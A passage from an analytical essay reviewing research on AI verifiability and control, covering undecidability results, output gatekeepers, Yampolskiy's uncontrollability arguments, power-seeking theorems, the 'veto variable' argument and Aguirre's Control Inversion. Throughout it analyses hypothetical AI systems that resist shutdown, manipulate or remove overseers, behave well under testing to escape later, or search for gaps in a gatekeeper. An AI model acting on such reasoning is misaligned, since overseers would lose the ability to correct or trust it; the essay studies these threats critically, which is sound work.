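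Time limits have a similar effect on ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle proves that if a rule covers only a program's first T steps, a checker can always decide whether the program complies. But for some programs, any checker that is always right must take essentially all T steps, so no general shortcut is faster than running the program.

### Building systems that people can check

In its February 2021 reply, CSER cited a formally verified operating system to show that engineers can verify particular programs. It added that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

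Pérez-Acle offers some support for this from simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat his checker. He concludes that the difficulty comes from adversaries rather than from typical programs, although random programs are a poor stand-in for a large trained model. Agency makes no difference to the proof, but it may matter in practice. A system with the goal of getting past its checker could search for the hard cases, whereas one without goals would meet them only by accident or because somebody put them there.

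In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make the most direct attempt to build systems outside the theorem's scope. They accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI after it is built, and want developers to build systems from components already proved to have the right properties. The systems should also be certain to halt. Ordinary neural networks meet this second requirement because they consist of a fixed number of operations.

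Melo and colleagues avoid checking every input by adding a judge, a program that inspects each output before release and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe dummy answer. The judge only has to examine the outputs that the model produces. Melo and colleagues recognise that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty. With a superhuman oracle, it may be most of the problem, because the judge would have to recognise, for example, a harmful drug design that no human chemist would spot.

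The guarantee of halting is also easy to lose. A language model writes one token at a time until it produces a marker for the end of its answer. That marker might never come, so developers stop the model after a fixed number of steps. If they place the model in a scaffold that calls it repeatedly, the combined system may run forever even though each call ends. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the whole process. The problem is the same whether the scaffold is booking flights for a customer or revising an essay.

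They also suggest giving the system a utility function of the form

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time until it exceeds every possible reward. A system that really maximised U would stop. But developers would first have to establish that it does maximise U, which is the kind of fact they wanted to be able to check in the first place. An external counter works whatever the system is trying to do. Even then, as Melo and colleagues say themselves, a system that halts may still be misaligned. A payroll program that opens the valve and then halts has still released the chlorine.

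Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this proposal solves only a local problem. He grants that exhaustive search can check any one fixed, finite system, though it may take a prohibitive amount of computation. But no procedure can certify a property across all possible finite configurations, and he argues that a system that rewrites itself needs such a certificate because it might turn into any of them. His objection has little force against a frozen tool, whose developers need a certificate only for the model they release.

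Alfonseca and colleagues rejected restricted systems for a different reason. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. In their view, a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors to take in the state of the world, and its programmers would need a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation.

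This is a claim about engineering, and Alfonseca and colleagues don't prove it. The choice of a Turing-complete language is very little evidence for it, since programmers also use such languages to write programs that print one line and stop. Even the hardest practical problems come with a time limit, since a forecast of an epidemic, for example, is useful only if it arrives before the epidemic is over. Their argument about the computation required is stronger, because a time limit that makes a system checkable in principle may still leave 10^4699 cases to check. As a fallback, they accept approximate checks with a small but positive error rate.

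A gatekeeper can also avoid having to decide whether every program is safe by admitting only those that come with a proof of safety. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code. Checking a proof can be quick even if finding it was very hard. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the system then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Pérez-Acle shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because any rulebook of n bits that never admits an unsafe program must leave out some safe program of about n bits. For safety, wrongly refusing a program is a better error than admitting an unsafe one, because only the refused program's usefulness is lost.

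### Where the dividing line falls

Whether these limits apply to a system does not depend on whether it is an agent. A heating controller might predict the room's temperature under each of three settings and pick the one that will bring it closest to 20 degrees. It is an agent, because it selects its output for the effect on the room. If it responds only to whole-degree readings from −20 to 50, an engineer can check all 71 cases in an afternoon. The payroll software has no goals, yet no procedure can correctly judge every pay rule a clerk might write.

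The theorem applies to a superhuman oracle as fully as to an agent if the oracle can write and run any code while working out an answer and some answers would be harmful. A predictor with fixed computation and limited input is outside the theorem's scope, but so is an agent with the same limits. People can reasonably ask for restrictions on what a system may run, which inputs it accepts, which actions it can take and what proof it must supply. Anyone who thinks that removing the system's goals would make it even safer needs an argument from outside computability theory.

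## Arguments from unpredictability, opacity and self-modification

The computability theorem applies to payroll software as much as to a superintelligence, so it cannot explain why greater intelligence would make a machine harder to control. In a 2022 paper, Yampolskiy tries to explain this by arguing that a lesser mind cannot predict a greater one, and that no explanation of a greater mind's decisions can be both faithful and understandable. He adds that any verifier must itself be verified, and that every safeguard eventually fails. None of these claims is about goals, so if they were true and sufficient to show that a machine is uncontrollable, removing its goals would not make it controllable.

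### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy tries to prove that no type of control gives people both safety and control with complete certainty. He begins with explicit control, under which a machine carries out commands almost literally, and imagines someone giving it the order "Disobey!" Obeying would require the machine to disobey, so it violates the order whatever it does, and he concludes that it is uncontrolled.

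Let D be the order "do not carry out D". A machine carries out D if and only if it does not carry out D. This contradiction resembles the one in the halting problem, and it shows that no machine can obey every order that someone can phrase.

The paradox requires only a command language in which people can refer to obedience, and none of the five properties. A route planner accepts only a starting point and a destination, so nobody can give it the paradoxical order. A sergeant can give that order to a private, but this doesn't show that privates are uncontrollable. A machine that replies "I cannot carry out that order" and waits for the next one has done no harm, and its off switch still works. The argument refutes only the definition of control as obedience to every possible order.

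Delegated control, where the machine decides what is good for people, is at the other extreme. Yampolskiy's example is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that these would be the wishes of a much-altered humanity, and that an AI enforcing them would be in charge of us. This objection does assume a general system with goals about the world and the power to act. He treats implicit and aligned control as intermediate points, at which people trade some safety for some control, and gives no separate proof for them.

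The trade-off assumes that autonomy increases with capability, but a route planner can get better at finding routes without doing any more of the driving. Where people still make the decisions, the only part of Yampolskiy's dilemma that applies is his observation that people give unsafe orders too.

### From the hardest case to the easier ones

Yampolskiy limits his analysis to the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He defends this choice by comparing it to practice in fields such as cryptography, where studying the worst case shows what a complete solution would require.

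Failure to control the hardest case would leave the easier cases open, just as people's inability to lift two tonnes doesn't show that they can't lift 50 kilograms. Even his inference from success with the hardest case to success with easier ones requires the easier system to be a special case of the harder one. Suppose someone controlled a self-improving superintelligence by giving it a stable wish to defer to people. That method would be useless for a predictor that has no wishes, or for payroll software.

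Some of Yampolskiy's conclusions go beyond this scope. He writes that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones, and he doesn't limit this claim to systems that improve themselves. He also reproduces a list of reasons for pessimism from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. One item, listed with a citation but no argument, is that building tools instead of agents "doesn't look tenable", or else runs into the same hazards. Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy asks future researchers to establish clear boundaries between controllable and uncontrollable systems. Finding such a boundary requires examining what each of his premises assumes.

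### Predicting moves and predicting outcomes

The proof of unpredictability comes from *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019). A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition, no person is that smart, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The unpredictability argument shows at most that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's actions. Anyone can predict what it will answer if asked to add two and two. Yampolskiy's formal claim allows for this, since he only denies that people can predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

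His own evidence comes from narrow systems. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which move it would make on any turn, only that it would try to win. So this kind of unpredictability requires only superior skill, not goals about the world, power to act, persistence, generality or self-modification.

Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Suppose a spectator considers each of 30 legal moves equally likely and is 99 per cent sure that the engine will win. Seeing the move gives her

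log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits of surprise,

while seeing the engine win gives her

log₂ (1/0.99) ≈ 0.014 bits.

Someone watching a strong chess engine can hardly predict its next move but can be nearly certain of the result. She can also predict that its moves will affect only the board, because its outputs can't change anything else. That remains true however well the engine plays, so a stronger engine would be no harder to contain, even though its moves would be harder to predict.

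Large-scale behaviour can also be easier to predict than details. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple rules. They found that the large-scale behaviour of some automata is predictable even though nobody can work out the details without running them.

A superhuman question-answerer is useful because it gives answers that people could not have predicted, but they still need to predict whether an answer will do harm. This is harder than for a chess engine, partly because the answers go to people. Yampolskiy reports MIRI's idea of strong cognitive uncontainability, in which an agent uses facts unknown to us to devise strategies that we could not recognise in advance as successful. The argument for expecting this is strongest in rich, partly unknown domains such as human psychology, because we know only some of the ways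 in which a paragraph can change a reader's mind, whereas we know all the rules of chess.

However, a strategy requires a goal. An oracle with the goal of getting its reader to do something could search for an unfamiliar way to persuade them. An oracle without such a goal may still cause effects nobody foresaw, such as a panic over a true answer, but it would not have chosen its words to produce them. The danger MIRI describes therefore requires both a goal about the world and a way to act in a domain that people understand poorly.

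Generality also makes a system's capabilities harder to predict. Aguirre points out that unexpected capabilities can emerge from training, so people can't predict even what types of things a system will be able to do. A chess engine's developers can say exactly what kinds of output it produces, but the developers of a general text predictor can't be sure they have found everything it can do, even after they have frozen it. Aguirre also notes that many AI systems are relatively passive and leave the actions to their users. If such a system has an undiscovered ability to design pathogens, the main danger is that somebody might ask it to design one.

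### Explanations that are faithful or understandable

Yampolskiy (2019) claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give.

Suppose a model advises a regulator to reject a drug after a calculation involving a hundred billion numbers. A fully accurate explanation might have to include the whole calculation, which nobody could follow. A one-page summary would be readable, but it might leave out whatever led the model to its recommendation.

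Yampolskiy supports the claim about understanding with a counting argument. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more, so no human mind could represent every state of those larger minds separately. This is a good argument against complete understanding, but people control many things they understand incompletely, as dam operators do without knowing the path of every drop of water behind the dam.

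A system can be opaque just because it is large and complex, so a frozen predictor with no goals can be as opaque as an agent built from the same network. Opacity may even have worse consequences in a tool, because a tool's safety depends more on the judgement of the person who reads its output.

People can sometimes check an answer without understanding how the system found it. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) includes among its types of verifiers programs that quickly check a proposed solution to a problem that may be very hard to solve. If a system finds the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, a laptop can multiply them and compare the result. Officials have no such test for a plan to reduce a city's traffic deaths, and might have to wait years to see whether it worked. How much opacity matters therefore depends on the question, and an agent's answer to the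 factoring problem is as easy to check as a tool's.

### Who checks the checker

A proof that a system is safe is only as reliable as whatever checked the proof. If a program checked it, something else has to check that program, and so on. Yampolskiy observes that the chain typically ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Letting a verifier certify itself doesn't help, since an error in the verifier might make it report that it is correct. He cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and estimates of 2.3 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of code.

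This regress doesn't depend on any of the five properties. It applies to Pythagoras' theorem, pocket calculators and a static tic-tac-toe program. Yampolskiy considers the tic-tac-toe program verifiable and "in every sense fully controllable", although nobody has verified its verifier beyond all doubt. If he is right that people can control the program, then control doesn't require certainty.

The first option is much more plausible. Yampolskiy himself concludes that probabilistic verification should be able to give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". If each of six checkers misses a particular error one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all six miss it one time in a million. Six copies of the same AI model would probably share many blind spots and do much worse. This is a reason to use different kinds of checker, but it gives no reason to think that a superhuman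 tool is uncheckable in a way that ordinary software isn't.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that only a general AI could fully audit a general AI, so the supervisor would need a supervisor of its own, and the same limits would apply at every level of the regress. Yampolskiy similarly holds that whatever controls a superhuman agent must be at least as smart as the agent. But a circuit breaker, which has no intelligence, can cut the power to a computer whatever the computer is running. A simple supervisor can be enough when a system affects the world only through a few known outputs. An oracle that writes free text needs a supervisor that can judge free text, so the regress is a real problem for such an oracle, whether or not it has goals.

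### Safety over unlimited time

Yampolskiy's "Fundamental Thesis of Security" is that every security system will eventually fail. He has also made this argument in an interview, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks down into premises. In this reconstruction, he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and equates it with writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Language models extracted the premises, so the wording may not be his.

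If p₁ is the chance that a safeguard fails in its first year, p₂ the chance that it fails in its second year if it survives the first, and so on, then the chance that it never fails is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

A safeguard with a 1 per cent risk of failing each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and it will almost certainly fail eventually. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 2 per cent, so the safeguard has at least a 98 per cent chance of never failing. Eventual failure is almost certain only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough.

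If a system keeps improving itself, there is good reason to expect its risk to stay constant or rise. The risk from a frozen system could plausibly fall as its operators find and repair faults in the safeguards, though new users and attackers would push it up again. The argument doesn't require persistence across tasks, because a model that forgets everything after each question can still answer a million questions a day, and any of them could expose a flaw.

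The argument requires that a single failure be catastrophic. Yampolskiy repeats the view that people will get only one chance at the worst case but may get several at easier ones. Doctors who test a medical question-answering system's advice on a few patients can correct its mistakes, but they may not get the chance if the system writes instructions for releasing a new virus and somebody follows them. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers catastrophic risks overstated. They found that both men regarded human extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about matters such as how fast capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

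### What self-modification adds

A safety proof applies to a particular program, so it lapses if the program changes, unless it also covers the change. According to one analysis that Yampolskiy quotes, somebody would have to repeat the proof for "every version of the code". He also quotes a concern based on Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A machine that judges its successors by its own standards of proof might therefore be unable to show that those standards are trustworthy.

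Gumbau Mezquita tries to turn this into a theorem. He represents self-modification by a rule Φ that turns a program x into its next version, Φ(x), and asks whether any procedure could decide, for every x, whether the update leaves the program's safety status unchanged. If the update depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, then whether the program keeps its safety status also depends only on what it does. By Rice's theorem, no such procedure exists for some updates. He infers that nobody can decide in general whether a program certified as safe will still be safe after its next update.

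His own example shows that this inference is hasty. In it, a "safe" program is one that answers every input, and the update makes a program answer at most one input, so no updated program is safe. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe therefore knows that the next one won't be. The only undecidable question in the example is whether the present version is safe.

His conclusion holds for other updates. Suppose a program answers a list of questions in order and deletes the first question when it updates. It counts as safe if its answer to the first question on its list is harmless. A certificate for the current version covers only that answer. Certifying the next version would require determining whether the program ever finishes the second question, which may amount to solving the halting problem.

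Even this rules out only a procedure that works for every program. A system that applied proof-carrying code to its own updates could keep changing and remain certified, though it would reject some safe updates.

He also calls any system "narrow" if its behaviour has stopped changing. A frozen oracle that knows every subject therefore counts as narrow, and a certificate for it can remain valid. A program that keeps rewriting itself to run faster but always gives the same outputs also counts as narrow.

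Freezing a system takes more than fixing its parameters, however. Koçak and colleagues attribute to Yampolskiy the premise that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, which undermines any guarantee about its properties. A model with fixed parameters could do something similar if it wrote notes to a file every evening and followed them the next morning. Its behaviour could change as much as the notes allowed, even though nobody had changed the model. The ability to write to persistent storage can therefore have the same effect as self-modification. To keep a certificate valid, the developers would also have to freeze the notes or erase them regularly, and control any outside text that the system treats as instructions.

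### When a frozen tool designs its successor

Suppose a company freezes a model completely and then asks it to design its successor. The old model has not modified itself, but the company and the model together have carried out the step from x to Φ(x), and the old certificate doesn't cover the new model.

Freezing still helps, because it lets people intervene between versions. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if people recheck a self-modifying system only after it changes, the new version acts before the check is done. Engineers can avoid this by keeping a new model switched off until they have tested it, and by scrapping it if it fails. Yampolskiy repeats his earlier proposal that every generation of a self-improving system should ideally produce a verifiable proof of its safety for outsiders to examine, and separate releases at least give them time to examine it.

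The engineers' checks are less useful if the engineers can't understand the design. Yampolskiy discusses Vinge's Principle, which implies that anyone who designs an agent more intelligent than themselves must approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. This applies even when engineers design a superhuman model themselves. If a superhuman tool produced the design, they may also be unable to explain its features.

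Who sets the objectives, whether anyone understands why the design works, and how often people reject an AI's proposals all matter more to this problem than how much of a new model's code the AI wrote. An AI could write every line to an engineer's detailed specification and decide almost nothing, or it could determine most of the result without writing any code, by choosing which experiments to run.

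A tool without goals about the world has no reason to hide anything in a successor it helps build, though it could still make a serious mistake. If training gave it a goal that nobody noticed, it could use the successor to affect the world even though it has no power to act itself. Freezing a tool therefore answers the argument from self-modification only for as long as people use that version. Each successor needs a new safety case that doesn't rely on what the old tool says about it.

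### Requisite variety

Yampolskiy also appeals to the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Under this law, a controller with R possible responses that faces D possible disturbances must allow at least D/R different outcomes, provided that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the controller's response is the same. If a museum's heating has two settings and the weather has six states, the galleries will have at least three different temperatures over time. A curator who wants a single temperature needs six settings.

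Yampolskiy combines this with a theorem by Conant and Ashby that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He argues that people can't model a superintelligence, so they can't regulate one. He adds that a superintelligence needs a vast range of responses to cope with the real world, and that restricting its outputs would take that range away.

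Ashby's law applies even when a system does not oppose its controller. The curator needs six settings to protect the paintings from the weather, although the weather isn't trying to damage them.

A controller needs to account for a machine's different outputs only if they affect the outcome the controller cares about. If a museum moves its paintings to a deep underground vault, the weather no longer changes the temperature around them, and one climate-control setting is enough. Similarly, a machine with no connection to a chlorine valve can produce any number of different outputs without opening the valve, and its controller can be sure of that without modelling how the machine works internally.

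An oracle's answers reach people and affect different readers in different ways. To block all the harmful answers and allow the rest, a gatekeeper needs only two responses, "release" and "withhold", but it has to know what each answer will do in order to choose between them. It can't rely entirely on learning this from mistakes. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby explains that a regulator which learns about disturbances only through its own errors can never be perfect, because if it made no errors it would receive no information. A thermostat can let a room cool slightly before it reacts, but a gatekeeper has to withhold instructions for a nerve agent before anyone uses them.

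An imperfect gatekeeper works less well against an oracle that is trying to get past it. Suppose the gatekeeper recognises 99 out of 100 equally common kinds of harmful answer. If an oracle that isn't trying to get past it gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 questions, a harmful answer gets through about once in a million questions. An oracle that was trying to do harm could look for the hundredth kind and give that answer every time.

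## Arguments from goals and conflict with humans

An oracle has a reason to look for gaps in its gatekeeper only if it has a goal that the gatekeeper obstructs. Several researchers argue that nearly any goal would give it such a reason, because a machine can pursue almost any goal better with more resources and without interruption. Machines with very different final goals would therefore find the same means useful, a thesis called instrumental convergence.

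The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for the thesis in 2008 with the example of a robot that plays chess. In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark (2026) quotes Omohundro's prediction that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have programmed it to do these things, but it can't win games while it is switched off, and more computing power helps it win more of them. In 2012 Bostrom listed five things that are useful for most goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Aguirre makes a similar argument with a robot that can't fetch coffee if somebody has switched it off, an example he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to TWiT's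 *Beyond Tool AI*.

Omohundro predicted that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources. Real chess engines do neither, because their goals concern only the board. To behave as he predicted, the robot would have to represent the world outside the board and prefer futures in which it keeps winning, so his prediction already assumes a goal about the world.

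### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The best-known attempt to turn instrumental convergence into mathematics is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains it in detail before criticising it. An agent moves between a finite number of states, one of which may be permanent shutdown. Each state has a reward, and the agent maximises its total reward over time, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is

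Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for s itself, V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can get by starting in s and acting optimally, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Roughly speaking, power is the average reward per step that the agent can secure from the next step onwards.

The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate regions of states, where the agent can reach each region only through the corresponding action. If one region offers everything the other does, apart from the names of the states, and possibly more, then entering it is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if we rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. Permanent shutdown is a region with a single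 state and no exits, so almost any region in which the agent can stay and do something offers at least as much.

A small case shows how the counting works. Suppose a machine can either shut down permanently or stay on and then settle permanently into one of three other states, and only the final state matters. Call the reward for shutdown r₀ and the other rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. If we draw all four independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so

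P(staying on is optimal) = P(max(r₁, r₂, r₃) > r₀) = 3/4.

With 99 other states instead of three, the probability would be 99 per cent. Shutdown is one outcome among many, so a goal picked at random is unlikely to favour it over all the others, even if the machine neither values its own existence nor dislikes anybody.

If all four rewards equal the same number c, staying on is no better than shutting down. By the formula above, the power of every state equals c, however many options it offers. A machine with no preference among outcomes might happen to stay on, but it would not accept any loss to prevent someone from switching it off. A weather model that only estimates the chance of rain falls even further outside the theorem's scope, because it has no reward function over states of the world to put into the formula.

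Indifference has zero probability when the four rewards are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, because all four would have to be equal, but developers don't build a predictor by drawing its goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) later replaced random goals with goals that an agent could have learned in training, and concluded that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. As Aaron Clark points out, their result still assumes that the agent learned such a goal. The theorem does not show whether a predictor learns one.

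The indifference also has to cover all outcomes. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent agent allocates resources among the regions of a universe. The agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to do so if it can use the resources better elsewhere. An agent that cares only about the far side of the Moon could therefore be very dangerous to people on Earth. This is the standard case of conflict, in which a machine is indifferent to human beings but not to other things. A machine would have no use for the resources if it were indifferent to all outcomes.

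### Why the theorems prove less than they seem to

Thorstad thinks the theorems fail to show that even agents would be dangerous. He distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power might help an agent achieve its goal, that the agent might therefore pursue power, and that it might pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that an agent would care so little about such things that it would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture, without extended argument, that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

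Thorstad's objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it might, for example, count sheep. If Dreamland has ten states in the small case above, the same calculation gives a probability of 10/13, or about 77 per cent, that entering it is optimal. If the counting argument predicts behaviour, engineers can make most agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland to enter. If a sensible agent would instead treat all ten states as much the same as being switched off, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

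Thorstad also objects to inferring what an agent is likely to want by counting rearrangements of its rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her increases the share of rearrangements that favour a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. A competent developer's training process wouldn't assign an agent's values at random either.

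This is a good objection to the statistics, but it leaves open how well training works. Thorstad mentions an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes, was rewarded when few looked dry, and learned to put a bucket over its head. He regards such failures as far too small, and such systems as far too simple, to support predictions of catastrophe. As evidence that newer systems understand more, he reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster. This shows that the model can recognise an atrocity, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had both a strong goal and an opportunity, because an agent can explain why an act is wrong and still do it, as a swindler can with fraud.

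Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He drops several of the special assumptions about rewards and environments, and concludes that the thesis contains "at least an element of truth". But he proves that we can't rank all of an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. Suppose an agent can either have a guaranteed choice between two outcomes or toss a coin, choosing freely among ten other outcomes if it wins and getting a single fixed outcome if it loses. An agent with one dream outcome would usually do better to toss the coin, while one that dreads a single outcome and is content with the rest would never do worse by taking the guaranteed choice, so neither option is more powerful regardless of the agent's goals.

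The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could always choose its favourite, so no other position would be better for it, whatever it wanted. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. These are also the agents that worry people most, so his result is less reassuring than Thorstad's criticism might suggest.

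Even if these criticisms are correct, an agent still has some reason to avoid shutdown if being switched off would prevent it from finishing its goal. The strength of this reason depends on what else the agent values and what it would lose by resisting.

### Goals that an override would interrupt

*The Veto Variable* derives this claim without counting goals at all. Let X* be how fully an agent expects to achieve its goal if nobody interferes, v the probability that people override it, and L the average loss if they do. The agent then expects to achieve

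X* − vL.

Suppose X* is 100, the chance of an override is 5 per cent and an override would lower what the agent achieves by 80. The agent expects to achieve 96. If it could reduce the chance of an override to 1 per cent, it would expect 99.2, so it would gain from doing this as long as the effort lowered its result by less than 3.2. It might reduce the chance harmlessly, by complying so well that nobody sees a reason to intervene. It might also make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or remove them. The argument doesn't establish which of these methods would lower its result the least.

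Aaron Clark adds that a benevolent goal is not enough to prevent the problem. An agent that aims to promote human welfare would defeat its own purpose by destroying humanity, but it could still manipulate the few people able to override it. If 50 people oversee a system that serves eight billion, a loss to the 50 may barely reduce total welfare. On some theories of welfare, however, everybody is worse off under a power they can't hold to account, so the loss would extend to the whole population. Clark accepts that this part of his argument fails on those theories.

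He is unusually explicit about the other conditions. The agent's goal must take time to achieve, and achieving it must require that the agent keeps running and that nobody changes the goal in the meantime. The agent must also be "settled", meaning that it sees no value in an override as a way to correct its mistakes. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes could be better off with them. Finally, the agent must have complete preferences, so that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or regards them as equally good. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed designing agents without complete preferences so that they don't resist shutdown, and the argument doesn't apply to those agents.

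A program that estimates tomorrow's chance of hail meets none of these conditions. It has no goal about the world that an override could frustrate, so X* and L are undefined. The argument might not apply even to an oracle with a goal, if printing an answer completed that goal.

This isn't the same as lacking a memory. A model that forgets every conversation could still pursue the same goal in each one, because its parameters are frozen. If the goal was to win an election for some candidate, switching the model off in August would thwart that goal, even though the model remembered nothing from July. A goal can also be dangerous even if it doesn't require the system to survive. *The Veto Variable* excludes goals that an agent can achieve by starting an irreversible process that no longer needs the agent. A system that persuaded somebody to release a virus might have no reason to resist shutdown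 the next morning, but by then shutdown wouldn't stop the virus.

How far ahead a system plans also affects whether people can test it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues focus on long-term planning agents that pursue a goal over long periods much more effectively than people. If such an agent would achieve more after its release, it has a reason to behave well while developers test it. A test may therefore reveal little unless it gives the agent a real opportunity to escape control, which would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that nobody should be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

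Their argument does not extend to a predictor without goals, which gains nothing from passing a test. Its answers in the laboratory are ordinary evidence of how it will answer similar questions elsewhere. But a planner pretending to be a predictor would give the same reassuring answers, so the developers would need another way to tell which they had built.

### Control Inversion

*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) makes a broader case that people could not control superintelligent agents. It defines meaningful human control by five requirements:

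- People can understand the system.
- They can change its goals.
- They can set boundaries to its behaviour.
- They can override its decisions.
- They can shut it down in an emergency.

Aguirre gives three arguments that this level of control over a superintelligence is "essentially unattainable". The first is that control is adversarial, and people would lose to a faster, more strategic and more capable opponent, whatever constraints were in place at the start. The second is that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be impossible or meaningless. The third is that companies develop AI under conditions that undermine whatever controls exist: competition, economic pressure to delegate, and the possibility that systems will spread by themselves.

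The adversarial argument depends entirely on the system having goals. A barometer that forecast the weather perfectly would still not be anyone's opponent. Even for agents, the argument needs a reason to expect serious conflict, so Thorstad's doubts about how much power agents would pursue also count against it. If such a conflict did arise, though, Aguirre's prediction about who would win is hard to dispute.

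His argument from speed and complexity is more interesting because it explicitly doesn't assume an adversary. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate her company does. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or almost 17 days. Jack Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that the company finds well-meaning ways to bypass her, because its work can't wait for somebody so slow and rarely available. She still has the authority to decide, but her staff have already carried out most decisions by the time she hears about them.

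Nobody in this story wishes the executive harm, but her staff have their own aims to pursue while she is asleep. Suppose the company were instead a reference library that answers any question in a microsecond and then does nothing until the next one. It could be a million times faster than she is without getting ahead of her. Speed threatens her control only if something keeps working between her instructions, either because it has its own goals or because she has told it to carry on without her.

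Even in the library case, the advice may be too complex for the executive to check, however honest it is. But she can still refuse to act on it, which the executive in Aguirre's story often can't do in time.

A system without goals would therefore satisfy some of Aguirre's five requirements much more easily than others. It would not resist an emergency shutdown, and people could override its recommendations by ignoring them. It would have no goals to change, although its developers might still need to retrain it to correct errors. Boundaries would be easier to set because the system would not look for ways around them, but it would be just as hard to understand.

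The argument from circumstances rests on assumptions about companies and governments, and on hardly any about the AI. A bank that waits for an employee to read every forecast may lose business to one that lets software trade on the forecasts immediately. Neither bank's predictor needs a goal. The pressure to delegate therefore applies to tools as well, although it causes harm by leading people to give a tool the power to act.

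Aguirre allows that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and made more capable only gradually, might in theory provide a way to control a superintelligence, but says this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. He also argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power from people, whereas tools grant it. Consistent with this, he advocates purpose-built tools under meaningful human control in the Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements*. His case for tools is strongest against the danger of an adversary and weaker against the danger that people will rely on advice they can't judge.

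### How small a goal is enough

A system without goals about the world has no motive to resist shutdown, manage its overseers or deceive its testers, so the power-seeking theorem, the veto argument, the argument about long-term planners and Aguirre's adversarial argument do not apply to it. Aguirre's arguments from complexity and competition still apply, and the system's answers can still be dangerous if they are mistaken or misused.

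In the small case with four final states, a system with almost no goals is considerably less safe than one with none. Even if the rewards differ by only a millionth, staying on is optimal with probability 3/4, because what is optimal depends only on which reward is highest. A very weak preference therefore has the same effect as a strong one if nothing competes with it.

In a predictor, accuracy would compete with it. Suppose training has produced a model that picks the answer *a* with the highest value of

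A(*a*) + εU(*a*),

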